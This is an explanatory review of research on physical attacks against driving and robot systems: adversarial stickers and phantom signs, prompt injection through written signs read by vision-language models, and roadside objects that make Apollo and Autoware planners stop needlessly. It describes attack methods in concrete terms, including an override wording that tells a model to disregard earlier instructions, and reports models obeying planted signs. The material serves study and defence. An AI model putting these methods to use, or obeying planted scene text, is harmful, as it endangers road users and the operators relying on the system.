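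In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) also simulated changes in the sign's position and size within the scene. Outdoors, at up to 30 feet, YOLO v2 missed a sign covered by their poster in 72.5 per cent of frames and one with stickers in 63.5 per cent. Faster R-CNN missed the sign with the poster in 40.2 per cent, although the team had designed the poster for YOLO. They left moving vehicles and complete driving systems to later work.

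These results established that a physical pattern could fool a standard detector. They were slow to become widely known, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a review from November 2019, still reported that doctored road signs were not currently dangerous to detectors.

A separate objection was that nobody would bother using stickers to hide a sign from a car. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) pointed out that an attacker could cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which takes far less expertise. Stickers do have an advantage, since a passer-by is more likely to report a missing sign than a scruffy one. More importantly, the paper noted that signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to be safe at a junction where it detects no sign. If it is, hiding the sign achieves little. The argument doesn't cover false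 signs, which may make a car brake unnecessarily.

### From one frame to a whole approach

Most of these results are percentages of video frames, but a driver or passenger cares whether the car recognises the sign before reaching it. Suppose a pattern fools each frame with probability 0.8, and the car misses the sign only if ten frames in a row fail. If the frames are independent, the probability of success for the attacker is

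0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11.

An attack that works on 80% of frames would then fool all ten on about 11% of approaches. If the car instead takes a majority vote over the same ten frames, the attacker needs to fool only six, and the attack would succeed on about 97% of approaches.

Independence is also a poor assumption, because frames a twentieth of a second apart show almost the same view in the same light. Suppose the light suits the pattern on four approaches out of five, and every frame fails on those four and none on the fifth. Each frame still fails with probability 0.8, but the probability of ten failures in a row is now 0.8 as well. If the car instead recognises the sign in exactly two of the ten frames on every approach, perhaps at a distance where the pattern works poorly, the average failure rate is again 0.8 but ten failures in a row never happen. A per-frame failure rate of 0.8 is therefore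 compatible with any success rate from 0 to 80 per cent, and a tester has to count complete approaches to find the attack's actual success rate.

### Tests on production cars

Several teams have reported successful attacks on individual products, though these reports do not show how common such weaknesses are. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, carried out in real driving. According to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), markings on a road led Tesla's Autopilot to follow a false lane towards oncoming traffic.

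*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, reports the first large comparison. The team tested four of these five car models but did not reveal which one they left out: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Manufacturers keep their recognition software secret, so the team designed its patterns on publicly available substitutes. According to Khan and colleagues, such black-box attacks are largely confined to cameras.

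The team reproduced three published methods for hiding a sign, by Eykholt and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues (2019) and Jia and colleagues (2022). They designed each pattern on two models and applied it to stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs, depending on which signs each car could recognise. They drove past each of the 30 resulting combinations three times. The car missed the sign every time in two combinations and recognised it every time in the rest. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent reported in the original papers for patterns transferred to other models.

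Both successes were against stop signs on the same car. Two of the six stop-sign attacks worked on it every time, so the average understates the risk for that car. The researchers estimate that their sample represents at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by all five brands, and a brand may use different systems in different models.

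Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars' memory had defeated many of the attacks. To check, they showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. Ordinary tracking software keeps an object in memory for about three seconds at most after it stops detecting it, whereas these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its location.

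With this kind of memory, a hiding attack has to work at every moment when the car could recognise the sign, while a false sign needs to work only once. Suppose the approach contains *m* intervals, each long enough for the car to store a sign, and the attack succeeds in interval *j* with probability *f*ⱼ. Then

probability of hiding a real sign = *f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₘ,

probability of creating a false one = 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂) … (1 − *f*ₘ).

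With five intervals and a probability of 0.5 in each, hiding succeeds 3 per cent of the time and creating a false sign succeeds 97 per cent of the time. The researchers applied these formulas to the three hiding methods, this time giving the attacker full knowledge of the detector:

| Distance from sign | Eykholt method | Zhao method | Jia method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
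| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| Average | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Estimate for a whole approach, with memory | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

The Eykholt method hid the sign almost perfectly beyond 20 metres but usually failed at 5 to 10 metres, where a single recognition is enough for the car to store the sign. For any given average success rate, uneven rates across distances lower their product, and so lower the chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach.

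Memory can explain only part of these results. The one car that didn't remember signs also resisted all six attacks on it, and the car that failed did have a memory, so some of the patterns must not have transferred to the manufacturers' models. The formulas also multiply probabilities as though the intervals were independent, but the road results were always three out of three or none out of three, which looks more like strong correlation.

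The low overall success rate may understate the risk at ordinary speeds, because the team drove at 5 mph, for safety, on the roof of a car park. A car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres at that speed, but just over two at 30 mph. If the car needs one second to store a sign and the attack works 80 per cent of the time in each second, the formula gives a hiding rate of about 5 per cent at 5 mph and 61 per cent at 30 mph.

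The evidence on false signs is less reassuring. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to produce patterns that resemble street art or advertising but detectors classify as road signs. In tests published in November 2025, they drove vehicles from two leading brands past each arrangement ten times. The vehicles displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing" sign in 97 per cent of runs.

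The gap between 97 and 6.67 per cent fits the prediction that false signs are easier, though the two studies used different patterns, signs and vehicles. The newer patterns also transferred better from one detector to another. Across eight detectors, the newer false stop signs succeeded 82.7 per cent of the time on average. An earlier false sign by Zhao and colleagues succeeded 98.6 per cent of the time on the detector its designers had used, but less than 7 per cent on six of the other seven.

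People and detectors seem to rely on different features. When Ma and colleagues told the generator to leave out the word "STOP", only 19 per cent of participants recognised a stop sign, but the detector still found one in 82 per cent of images. Removing the usual shape or colour lowered the detector's rate more than removing the word did. The disguise was imperfect. In a survey of 121 people, 21 per cent took the final patterns for real signs, and only 41 per cent thought the images likely to appear in daily life.

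In both studies of production cars, an observer watched the dashboard, and neither study measured braking. A sign shown on the dashboard may only inform the driver. Ma and colleagues tested the effect on driving in a simulator, where their false stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs and three competing designs never made it stop. The simulated car detected their sign from much farther away than the others, which left it time to react.

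Work published in 2026 has mostly explored new ways of presenting a pattern. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) placed an infrared display in front of real signs. Research classifiers often labelled the stop sign "No Vehicles" at distances from 5 to 20 metres. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), pedestrians carried parts of a pattern that worked only when they walked close together, so they could switch off the attack by separating. Some versions made the detector report a stop sign in many frames, but the vehicle did not stop. The researchers left the explanation for future work.

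### Phantom objects

An attacker may need only a recognisable picture of a sign or a person, rather than an adversarial pattern. Such a picture, called a phantom, is projected onto a surface or shown on a screen, and the software treats it as the real thing. The detector labels the picture correctly in a sense, but no part of the system determines that it is only a picture.

In *MobilBye* (2019), researchers used a projector mounted on a drone to display traffic signs to a moving car, and the car's Mobileye driver-assistance unit accepted them. *Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020) showed signs so briefly that a human driver might miss them, by inserting a few frames of a road sign into a video of the kind that plays on digital billboards. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)*, 0.42 seconds was enough to affect a Tesla and 0.125 seconds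 to affect a Mobileye device. In one demonstration, a Tesla on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road.

Operators of more heavily automated vehicles, including Cruise, replied that their cars also use lidar, which a projected image does not affect. Lidar helps against a phantom pedestrian, because it would measure empty road where the camera showed a person. It helps less against a phantom sign on a billboard, because it would detect a solid, flat surface beside the road whether the sign was real or a phantom, and the car depends on the camera to tell what is on that surface.

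Printing makes the attack even simpler. *bAdvertisement* (2022) hid a traffic sign in a printed advertisement of the sort that buses carry. An attacker could alter the design at the printing house and would not need to be near the road when a car passed it. The target, a Mobileye 630 PRO, ignored colour and context, so it recognised the sign even in the wrong colours and in the middle of an advertisement. Similar mistakes happen without an attacker. The same paper shows a Tesla reporting a Burger King sign as a stop sign and the moon as a yellow traffic light.

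*PHANTOM* (2025) used anamorphic images, which look distorted from most positions but like a solid object from one. In the CARLA driving simulator, the images fooled the detector every time in sunny and cloudy weather once the car was 7 to 8 metres away, and the car braked hard. The researchers warn of rear-end collisions, particularly at 50 mph, where the car has only 0.18 seconds between detection and the risk of a collision. But full braking for 0.18 seconds would slow a car by only about 3 mph, so the danger depends on whether the car keeps braking after passing the image. The simulation also doesn't show how a production car, with its own detector and other sensors, would respond.

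### Camouflage and decoys

Some of the tricks soldiers use to hide from human observers also work on software, while other tricks work only on software. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a test by DARPA, the US military's research agency, of a system for detecting people. Engineers spent six days improving the system while Marines walked around in front of it. They then put it in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected.

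All eight Marines succeeded. Two somersaulted for about 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked up disguised as a fir tree. A human guard would have spotted most of them at once. The detector had learned from people who were walking, and its training included nothing like a somersaulting Marine. The Marines only had to guess what the developers had left out, without knowing anything about the model or doing any calculations. The story is an official's recollection rather than a published experiment, so it includes no detection rate and no indication of how much retraining would have helped.

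Evidence from war is harder to interpret. In 2023, satellite images showed car tyres covering the wings and bodies of Russian Tu-95 bombers at Engels air base. That September, a NATO official told CNN that the alliance believed the tyres were meant to protect the aircraft against drones, but did not know whether they would have any effect. A year later, Schuyler Moore, the first chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer-vision models have difficulty identifying an aircraft with tyres on its wings.

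Moore's remark is about how tyres affect recognition software. It is an inference that Russia put them on its bombers for that reason, perhaps to confuse missiles that compare a camera image with a stored picture of the target. The tyres might also have been a crude shield against small explosives. Neither official offered test results, and a bomber covered in tyres may survive because of air defences or because nobody attacked it.

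Decoys exploit the opposite error, in which the software reports a target where there is nothing of value. An inflatable tank only has to match the features the detector uses, which may be fewer than a person would check. If the software learned mainly from outlines seen from above, a painted silhouette could fool it when it relies on a camera, though a sensor that measures height or heat could still expose the decoy.

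## Can a written sign take control of a machine that reads?

Stickers on a stop sign work by making software mislabel the sign. Some newer machines can read any text in view, so a stranger may be able to redirect them with a sign that the software reads correctly. These machines use a vision-language model, which can answer questions about a picture in ordinary sentences. Researchers have used such models to choose actions for robot arms, drones and experimental cars.

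### How a picture can carry an instruction

The operator gives the model a written prompt, such as "choose a rooftop that is safe to land on", and the camera supplies an image. As Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, describe the process, the model's answer is

*y* = *L*(*V*(*I*), *T*(*p*)).

*V* converts the image *I* into numbers, and *T* converts the prompt *p* into numbers of the same kind. The language model *L* combines them and writes the answer *y*, such as "the left rooftop", which the drone's other software acts on.

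Because the prompt and the image share one format, the model can connect the word "rooftop" in the prompt with a rooftop in the image. It can also connect the prompt with a sentence painted on the roof. The model can't tell from the image who wrote that sentence or whether they had authority over the drone.

Written words can also outweigh an object's appearance. According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), CLIP, an early vision-language model, classified objects by the handwritten labels that researchers stuck on them. In a later benchmark of 99 models, misleading text lowered accuracy by 26 per cent on average. A false label changes what the model reports about an object, but a written instruction may change what the robot does. Such an instruction is a prompt injection delivered through a camera instead of a file or web page.

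### Searching for a sign that works

The attacker in *CHAI* can show a sign to the camera but cannot touch the vehicle or alter its software. They don't know the model's internal workings, but they can send it test images beforehand. *CHAI* assumes they also know the operator's prompt, on the grounds that product documents often disclose such prompts.

Simply showing a model a written order often fails to control it. In one street scene, the model correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign reading "Go Onward". It also stopped when the sign read "Proceed", but drove on when the team changed only that sign's colours.

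The team therefore searched for wording and appearance together. If *π* stands for a sign's wording and colours, the search looks for the *π* that maximises

number of images *i* for which *f*(*p*, *I*ᵢ with sign *π*) = *y*ᵢ′.

Here *f* is the whole model and *y*ᵢ′ is the answer the attacker wants for image *I*ᵢ. The search uses many images because the attacker cannot know exactly where the camera will be.

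In the first stage, a second language model proposes short phrases. The program tests each one on the target model as a plain sign and returns the result to the second model to help it improve the next proposal. In the second stage, the program takes about ten of these phrases and tests random combinations of phrase, letter colour and background colour. It keeps the most successful combinations, makes similar ones more likely in the next batch, and repeats.

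The researchers tried the method on three tasks. A drone had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one, in images from a simulator. DriveLM, a research driving system, had to choose a manoeuvre from real street photographs with a sign added digitally. CloudTrack, a drone tracking system, had to find a police car in simulated streets. They then printed signs and tested them on a small robotic car with another vehicle blocking its path.

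On the images used in the search, the signs succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-4o 72.8 per cent of the time in landing and 81.8 per cent in driving. The success rate for tracking is up to 95.5 per cent in the paper's introduction, but 92 to 92.5 per cent in its detailed results. The figures below show how often each model gave the attacker's answer with and without a sign, both for images the search had not used and for the robotic car.

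| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5-8B, no sign | InternVL2.5-8B, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Robotic car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robotic car, sign to the side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The often-quoted success rate of at least 87 per cent on a real vehicle applies only to GPT-4o. InternVL, a smaller model with public parameters, followed signs less often but was also less competent. In driving, it made the mistake the attacker wanted a third of the time with no sign present, so the sign raised that rate by only 18 percentage points.

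Choosing the right words mattered most in tracking, where good wording in plain colours already succeeded 87 per cent of the time against GPT-4o. In landing, the same approach managed only 26 per cent, and adding the colour search raised it to 73 per cent. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in driving examples, so a passer-by might not understand what a sign was telling the car to do. (A conventional adversarial patch did much worse, succeeding 10 per cent of the time on another model.)

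In a separate simulated flight, a sign diverted the drone to a roof strewn with debris in 92 per cent of runs. Without the sign, the drone always chose the clear roof.

"Command hijacking" describes some of these results better than others. The driving signs contained orders, but the landing sign in the simulated flight contained a false statement about the roof, and a tracking sign put the police force's name on a civilian car. Forged police markings might fool a human observer too. The robotic car is a clearer case of a system wrongly following a sign, because GPT-4o's written explanation included the risk that moving forward could cause a collision, then cited the sign as a reason to think it was safe.

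### Which signs work, and on which models

*CHAI* covered only two models, both old by the standards of 2026. Later studies include newer ones, and their results vary widely.

In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) placed one of 20 printed notes on a table where a robot arm was to sort fruit and vegetables into coloured baskets. They photographed the table and asked each AI model for a plan. The notes succeeded in 27 per cent of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4 per cent with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. The arm never moved, so the study measured only the plans.

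Notes that only labelled a basket never worked. Notes presented as coming from an operator, a safety procedure or the system itself worked best, succeeding in 57 to 80 per cent of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the operator's command. A more detailed command sometimes made the attacks more successful. Notes meant to change the sorting rule always failed when the command named only the fruit's destination, but succeeded 20 per cent of the time on GPT-4o and 38 per cent on Gemini when the command spelled out the full rule.

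In almost every successful attack, the model's written reasoning mentioned the note. Qwen mentioned the notes less often than GPT-4o did, and it also rejected most of those it mentioned. When its reasoning mentioned a note, Qwen followed it about 21 per cent of the time, compared with about 77 per cent for GPT-4o. The researchers attribute Qwen's resistance to inattention and say that it complied whenever its reasoning mentioned a note, which seems inconsistent with their own counts.

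Distance limits these attacks. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) put signs in the path of a small ground vehicle and tested six older models. The attacks succeeded 80 to 98 per cent of the time overall. For GPT-4o, success fell from 93 per cent at 1 metre to 36 per cent at 5 metres, and to 12 per cent when the camera was 60 degrees to the side of the sign. A car at 30 mph covers 5 metres in less than half a second. An attacker could use a larger sign, but in simulation GPT-4o mostly ignored signs that filled only 3 per cent of a street image. The study also used a lenient standard, counting an attack as successful if the target word appeared anywhere in the response.

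A sign can cause harm even when the model is not driving anything. In *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested signs on 12 models, using photographs taken with smart glasses in more than 200 places. A visually impaired wearer might ask whether the way ahead is safe, and a sign near some stairs could lead the model to answer that the path is flat. The highest success rates were 96 per cent in simulated settings and 60 per cent in real ones. These studies had all appeared by August 2026, so they do not cover models released since.

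### A warning or a trap

The simplest defence is to stop the model from reading. When Samarakoon and colleagues blanked out all text in the images, every attack failed on all three models. Telling the models to ignore written instructions in the scene was less reliable, and 6.7 per cent of attacks on GPT-4o still succeeded. When the same model checked its plan in a separate call, 4.1 per cent succeeded. None of these defences harmed fruit sorting, but the researchers note that they could harm a robot that has to read medicine labels.

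A car also needs to read some signs. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, give the example of a "TURN RIGHT" sign, which may direct the car around a roadblock, point to a car park irrelevant to the journey, or lure the car over a cliff. They call the problem of deciding which signs should override the user "trust boundary confusion".

They call ignoring a real warning "fail-closed", although security engineers normally use that term for a system that blocks access or stops when something goes wrong. If a car drives past a real "Road Closed" sign, that is a wrongful action. Obeying a malicious sign is also a wrongful action if the sign sends the car over a cliff, but it is wrongful withholding if the sign makes the car stop on a clear road.

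To test both errors, the team paired users' instructions with helpful and misleading text. In the image-editing part of the dataset, a helpful message might be a copyright notice, and a misleading one might be an instruction to make an indecent edit. In the household-robot part, a helpful message might be a notice that a microwave was out of use. The main evaluation used 250 editing cases and 100 robot cases. The team counted a message as followed if the resulting plan was closer to the message's goal than to the user's.

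Most of the seven models could read the text more than 80 per cent of the time, but they did not necessarily use it well. The table shows how often each model followed misleading and helpful messages, before and after the team added its defence.

| Model | Misleading, before | Helpful, before | Misleading, after | Helpful, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 65.0% | 0.7% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 3.7% | 0% | 97% |
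| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% | 45.3% | 0.7% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% | 9.3% | 3.3% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 90% |
| InternVL3-8B | 3.0% | 5.0% | 2.3% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 0% | 3.0% | 0% | 38% |

GPT-5 followed none of the misleading messages, but it also ignored more than 96 per cent of the helpful ones, so it would be a poor choice for a robot that has to heed warnings.

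More forceful wording could make misleading messages more effective. On GPT-4o, adding text telling the model to disregard earlier instructions and saying that its task was complete raised the messages' average success rate from 7.8 to 28.7 per cent. Adding warnings and symbols to that text lowered the rate to 4.7 per cent, perhaps because the long preamble obscured the instruction.

### Deciding which signs to follow

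Chang and colleagues report that six earlier defences discarded too many helpful messages. The clearest example was a filter that treated all embedded instructions as attacks, so it blocked every helpful message along with every misleading one. Ordinary text-recognition software also let through few misleading messages, but GPT-4o followed at most 36 per cent of the helpful ones.

The criticism is less fair to some of the other defences. When a vision-language model transcribed the text first, GPT-4o followed more helpful messages than it did with no defence, for all seven styles of wording. Two more defences, image compression and coarser colours, were meant to stop invisible noise that an attacker had calculated from the model's parameters. They stopped most of it, but they also erased helpful messages that the researchers had encoded in the same way. That loss matters little in practice,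 because genuine messages such as roadworks notices are not encoded in invisible noise.

The team's own defence calls the model three times. The first call lists all the text and symbols in the scene without acting on them. The second compares them with the user's instruction and a set of safety rules, and classifies them as helpful or misleading. The third makes a plan that follows the sign if it was classified as helpful, and the user's instruction otherwise.

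The first two steps are both necessary. With only the first, Gemini followed 36 per cent of misleading messages, up from 5.5 per cent, because it detected the signs but had no means of evaluating them. With both steps, most models followed more than 95 per cent of helpful messages and about 3 per cent or fewer of misleading ones.

Those averages include some weak results. DeepSeek still followed only 38 per cent of helpful messages. The defence let through 34 to 56 per cent of the invisible-noise attacks, while simple compression let through 8 per cent or less. Three calls also take longer than one, which could matter in a moving car. Most of the test cases concerned image editing, so a high score may partly reflect an ability to recognise copyright notices.

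The physical evidence comes from a few demonstrations. A robot arm using GPT-4o ignored a handwritten note saying the paint on a toy was wet, and another time refused a legitimate request because a nearby artwork contained the word "stop". The defence corrected both errors. It also made a simulated driver stop at a "Road Closed" sign and ignore a billboard that said "TURN RIGHT", but the team created those scenes by editing street photographs and reported no success rate for them.

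A machine cannot always tell from a sign's content whether it is malicious, because a fake "Road Closed" sign can be identical to a genuine one. Burbano and colleagues point out that a smart speaker could accept instructions only from household members, but a car on a public street has to respond to strangers, such as workers directing traffic. They argue that the machine should instead check whether an instruction fits the situation.

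A car could decide whether to obey a sign by weighing the harm of wrongly obeying it against the harm of wrongly ignoring it. If driving into a closed road is 99 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the car should obey a "Road Closed" sign that has more than a 1 per cent chance of being genuine. If driving through a crossing with pedestrians on it is 99 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the car should obey a "Proceed" sign there only if it is more than 99 per cent sure the sign is genuine. A car that followed this rule would resist the "Proceed" signs in *CHAI*, but almost anyone with a convincing fake "Road Closed" sign could make it stop.

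### How far this reaches vehicles on the road

None of these experiments took control of a production car. Conventional sign-recognition software chooses from a fixed list of labels, so it cannot carry out an arbitrary sentence on a placard. Burbano and colleagues acknowledge that their attack depends on the vehicle having a vision-language model. In January 2026, Ling and colleagues wrote that the need for quick responses still limited the use of such models in safety-critical driving control, but that vehicles increasingly used them in supporting roles.

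Waymo's published design is an intermediate case, because its vision-language model can prompt a detour but does not drive the car alone. To make the car hit a pedestrian, a sign that misled this model would probably still have to get past the faster component and the layer that checks each path. Prompting a needless detour might be easier, since a detour can be safe and so pass that check. These are inferences from the design, because none of these studies tested a Waymo car.

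Research systems give language models more control. *ReasonBreak* (2026) studies driving models that produce both written reasoning and a path for the car, but it corrupted their text input and left the camera images unchanged. A sign could also delay a machine without giving it an order. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) examines text in a scene that makes a robot's model reason for too long, so the robot responds late.

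## How can a vehicle be stopped by things it sees correctly?

A few ordinary objects beside the road may be enough for an attacker to stop a self-driving car, without printing a sign or forging a signal. This can happen even when the car's software detects and locates every object correctly. The error comes later, when the planner decides it isn't safe to continue.

*Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) calls this semantic denial of service. A conventional denial-of-service attack might flood a website with requests until it stops responding. A semantic one leaves the software running normally but makes it decide too cautiously, so the car does its job much worse or not at all. The researchers looked for cars that stopped suddenly or permanently, and for cars that gave up a manoeuvre their route required, such as a turn or a lane change.

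The attacker in the study could use only things that a sensible driver would pass, such as boxes on the verge, parked bicycles, pedestrians on the pavement and cars keeping to their own lanes. A box in the middle of the lane would also stop a car, but the study excluded this method because the car ought to stop there, so the attack would not exploit a flaw in the planner.

The team expected such flaws to be common, because a single fatal crash can ruin a driverless-car company but a needless stop rarely does. They cited a passenger's video in which a Waymo car sat for more than ten minutes near cones that weren't blocking its way. The car's display showed its surroundings correctly, so they suspected the planner, though they had no official explanation. The car called for remote help twice, which made matters worse, and a road crew eventually came.

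### An empty lane that counts as blocked

The simplest example comes from version 5.0 of Baidu's Apollo. Before following a lane, Apollo's planner calculates the lane's usable width. It adds a safety margin of 0.4 metres around each stationary object, and wherever that margin reaches into the lane, it moves the lane's edge inwards. If the remaining width is less than the car's, which is 2.11 metres by default, the planner treats the lane as blocked.

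The narrowest urban lanes are 2.7 metres wide. If a cardboard box stands right beside each edge, but outside the lane, the planner calculates

2.7 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 1.9 metres.

The car needs 2.11 metres, so the planner reports the lane as blocked even though nothing is in it. On a single-lane road, the car stops and stays there.

The same arithmetic shows how far the boxes can be from the lane. Let *w* be the lane's width, *m* the margin, and *g*₁ and *g*₂ the gaps between each box and the nearer edge, neither of them larger than *m*. The remaining width is

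*w* − (*m* − *g*₁) − (*m* − *g*₂).

With Apollo's figures, this is less than 2.11 metres whenever *g*₁ and *g*₂ add up to less than 0.21 metres, so each box can stand about 10 centimetres outside the lane. A single box isn't enough, because it leaves at least 2.3 metres. In a lane wider than 2.91 metres, no arrangement of boxes outside the lane triggers the flaw. The boxes don't have to face each other. In Apollo 6.0, which has the same flaw, they can be up to 5 metres apart along the road.

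A car 2.11 metres wide in the middle of a 2.7-metre lane has about 30 centimetres to spare on each side. A human driver would probably slow down and go through. Apollo requires 40 centimetres, which is more than the lane allows.

Autoware has a similar flaw, with a margin of 1.2 metres, though its code is quite different. According to Wan and colleagues, two boxes can stop it in any single lane up to 4.35 metres wide, which includes most ordinary roads. In a 2.7-metre lane, each box can be more than 80 centimetres outside the edge, where few passers-by would connect it with the stranded car.

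### Searching for needless stops

Software testers can recognise a collision easily, but a needless stop looks the same as a sensible one. Wan and colleagues therefore needed a definition of when a car ought to keep going. They called it a planning invariant. It names a driving situation, sets limits on where objects may be and how they may move, and states what the planner must do as long as every object respects those limits. For a car following a lane, it amounts to

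if every object in the scene stays clear of the car's path, then the planner does not stop.

The meaning of "stays clear" depends on the object. A box or a parked bicycle must be completely outside the lanes the car plans to use. A pedestrian may stand or walk beside the road but may not head towards the car or its lanes. Another vehicle may follow behind the car or drive in a lane unrelated to the car's route. These limits come from common driving norms, such as the advice in a driver's handbook.

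Their testing tool, PlanFuzz, uses fuzzing, which means it runs a planner's code repeatedly on altered scenes. It adds objects of random type, size and position to a recorded scene. If an object breaks the invariant's limits, the tool moves it to the nearest position within them, so a box that lands in the lane ends up just outside the lane. The tool then gives any vehicles and pedestrians speeds and paths that obey traffic rules. If the planner still stops the vehicle, PlanFuzz has found a flaw.

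Random placement alone would be slow, because the planner's decision doesn't show how close a scene came to causing a stop. Suppose one box stands at the left edge of the 2.7-metre lane and another stands 30 centimetres outside the right edge. The planner calculates 2.2 metres of room and drives on. With the second box 25 centimetres outside, it calculates 2.15 metres and still drives on. At 20 centimetres, it calculates 2.1 metres and the car stops. A tester who saw only the decisions couldn't tell that the second attempt came closer to causing a stop than the first.

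PlanFuzz also measures how close the program came to deciding to stop. It finds the comparisons in the code that lead to that decision, such as the one between the remaining width and 2.11 metres, and records how far each was from changing its result. In the example, the difference shrinks from 9 centimetres to 4 before the decision changes. The tool keeps the scenes that came closest to a stop, swaps and alters their objects, and tries again.

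The tool is for developers, since it needs the planner's source code. Someone also has to write the invariants and mark the places in the code that represent a stop. One of the researchers, who knew the code, marked these places in less than an hour. An attacker on the street needs only the boxes and an idea of where to put them.

### Nine flaws in three planners

PlanFuzz tested Apollo 3.0, Apollo 5.0 and Autoware on 40 simulated drives covering eight driving situations. It gave each planner the true position and size of every object, so perception errors couldn't explain the results. It found nine flaws, seven in both versions of Apollo and two in Autoware.

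| Planner | What the car is doing | What the attacker adds | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Following a lane | Objects outside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Changing lanes | A car close behind | Lane change never happens |
| Apollo | Using the oncoming lane to pass a parked vehicle | Another vehicle or object in front of the parked one | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Using the oncoming lane to pass a parked vehicle | An object off the road | Permanent stop |
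| Apollo | Crossing at traffic lights | A person standing off the road | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Crossing at traffic lights | A person walking away from the junction | Emergency stop, possibly permanent |
| Apollo | Crossing at a stop sign | Parked bicycles off the road | Permanent stop |
| Autoware | Following a lane | Objects outside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Autoware | Following a lane | Vehicles moving in other lanes | Emergency stop |

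The researchers report that eight of the flaws can keep a car from its destination, and that seven of those can stop it permanently. The seven include the one involving the pedestrian who is walking away, but the researchers acknowledge that this person will eventually leave the junction, so six is a safer figure for permanent stops.

The bicycle flaw arises from how Apollo yields at four-way stops. Apollo lists the vehicles and bicycles that arrived before it and waits for them to go. But it counts anything within 5 metres of the centre of a lane, and even motorway lanes are only about 3.6 metres wide, so a bicycle parked beside the road can get onto the list. Because the parked bicycle never moves, Apollo keeps waiting. Apollo has time limits that should end such a wait, but none of them works when there are two parked bicycles.

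The lane-changing flaw can affect ordinary traffic too. Apollo treats another vehicle as occupying the target lane if any part of it is within 2.5 metres of that lane's centre. If lanes are *w* metres wide, a car 2.11 metres wide in the middle of the neighbouring lane has its nearer side at a distance of

*w* − 1.055 metres.

This distance is less than 2.5 metres when the lanes are narrower than about 3.55 metres. On most roads, a car that follows closely in the middle of its own lane therefore keeps Apollo from moving over. In a 3.6-metre lane, the follower need only drift 5 centimetres to one side. An attacker who keeps following can spoil each new route Apollo calculates.

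For Autoware, the team simulated the whole attack, from sensing to action. The car braked for two boxes beside a clear road, stopped about 10 metres short of them, and was still there half an hour later. *Demo*, a short companion paper by Wan, Shen and colleagues, showed a worse outcome, in which the sharp stop on a motorway exit caused a rear-end collision.

They also tried the arrangement in a car park, with a cardboard box and a dustbin on either side of a marked lane 3.5 metres wide. For safety, a person drove the car while its lidar recorded the scene, and they then ran Autoware's software on the recording. The software detected both objects correctly and produced a decision to stop in every frame. This is good evidence that the flaw also occurs with real sensor data, but the software never controlled the car in this test.

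PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find a flaw, compared with 208 seconds without its distance measure and 165 without the step that moves objects out of the way. A general-purpose fuzzer found nothing in 24 hours. The comparison favours PlanFuzz somewhat, because every run began from a scene in which it had already succeeded. The researchers checked each flaw by hand and found no false alarms, but a search like this can't prove that a planner has no other flaws.

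### Why a smaller margin is not a simple fix

Only one of the nine flaws looks like a programming mistake. Before using the oncoming lane, Apollo checks whether something is blocking its view, and an apparent error in that check makes it treat a box off the road as an obstruction. A patch should fix this error. The other eight flaws come from margins and rules that do what their designers intended but are too strict.

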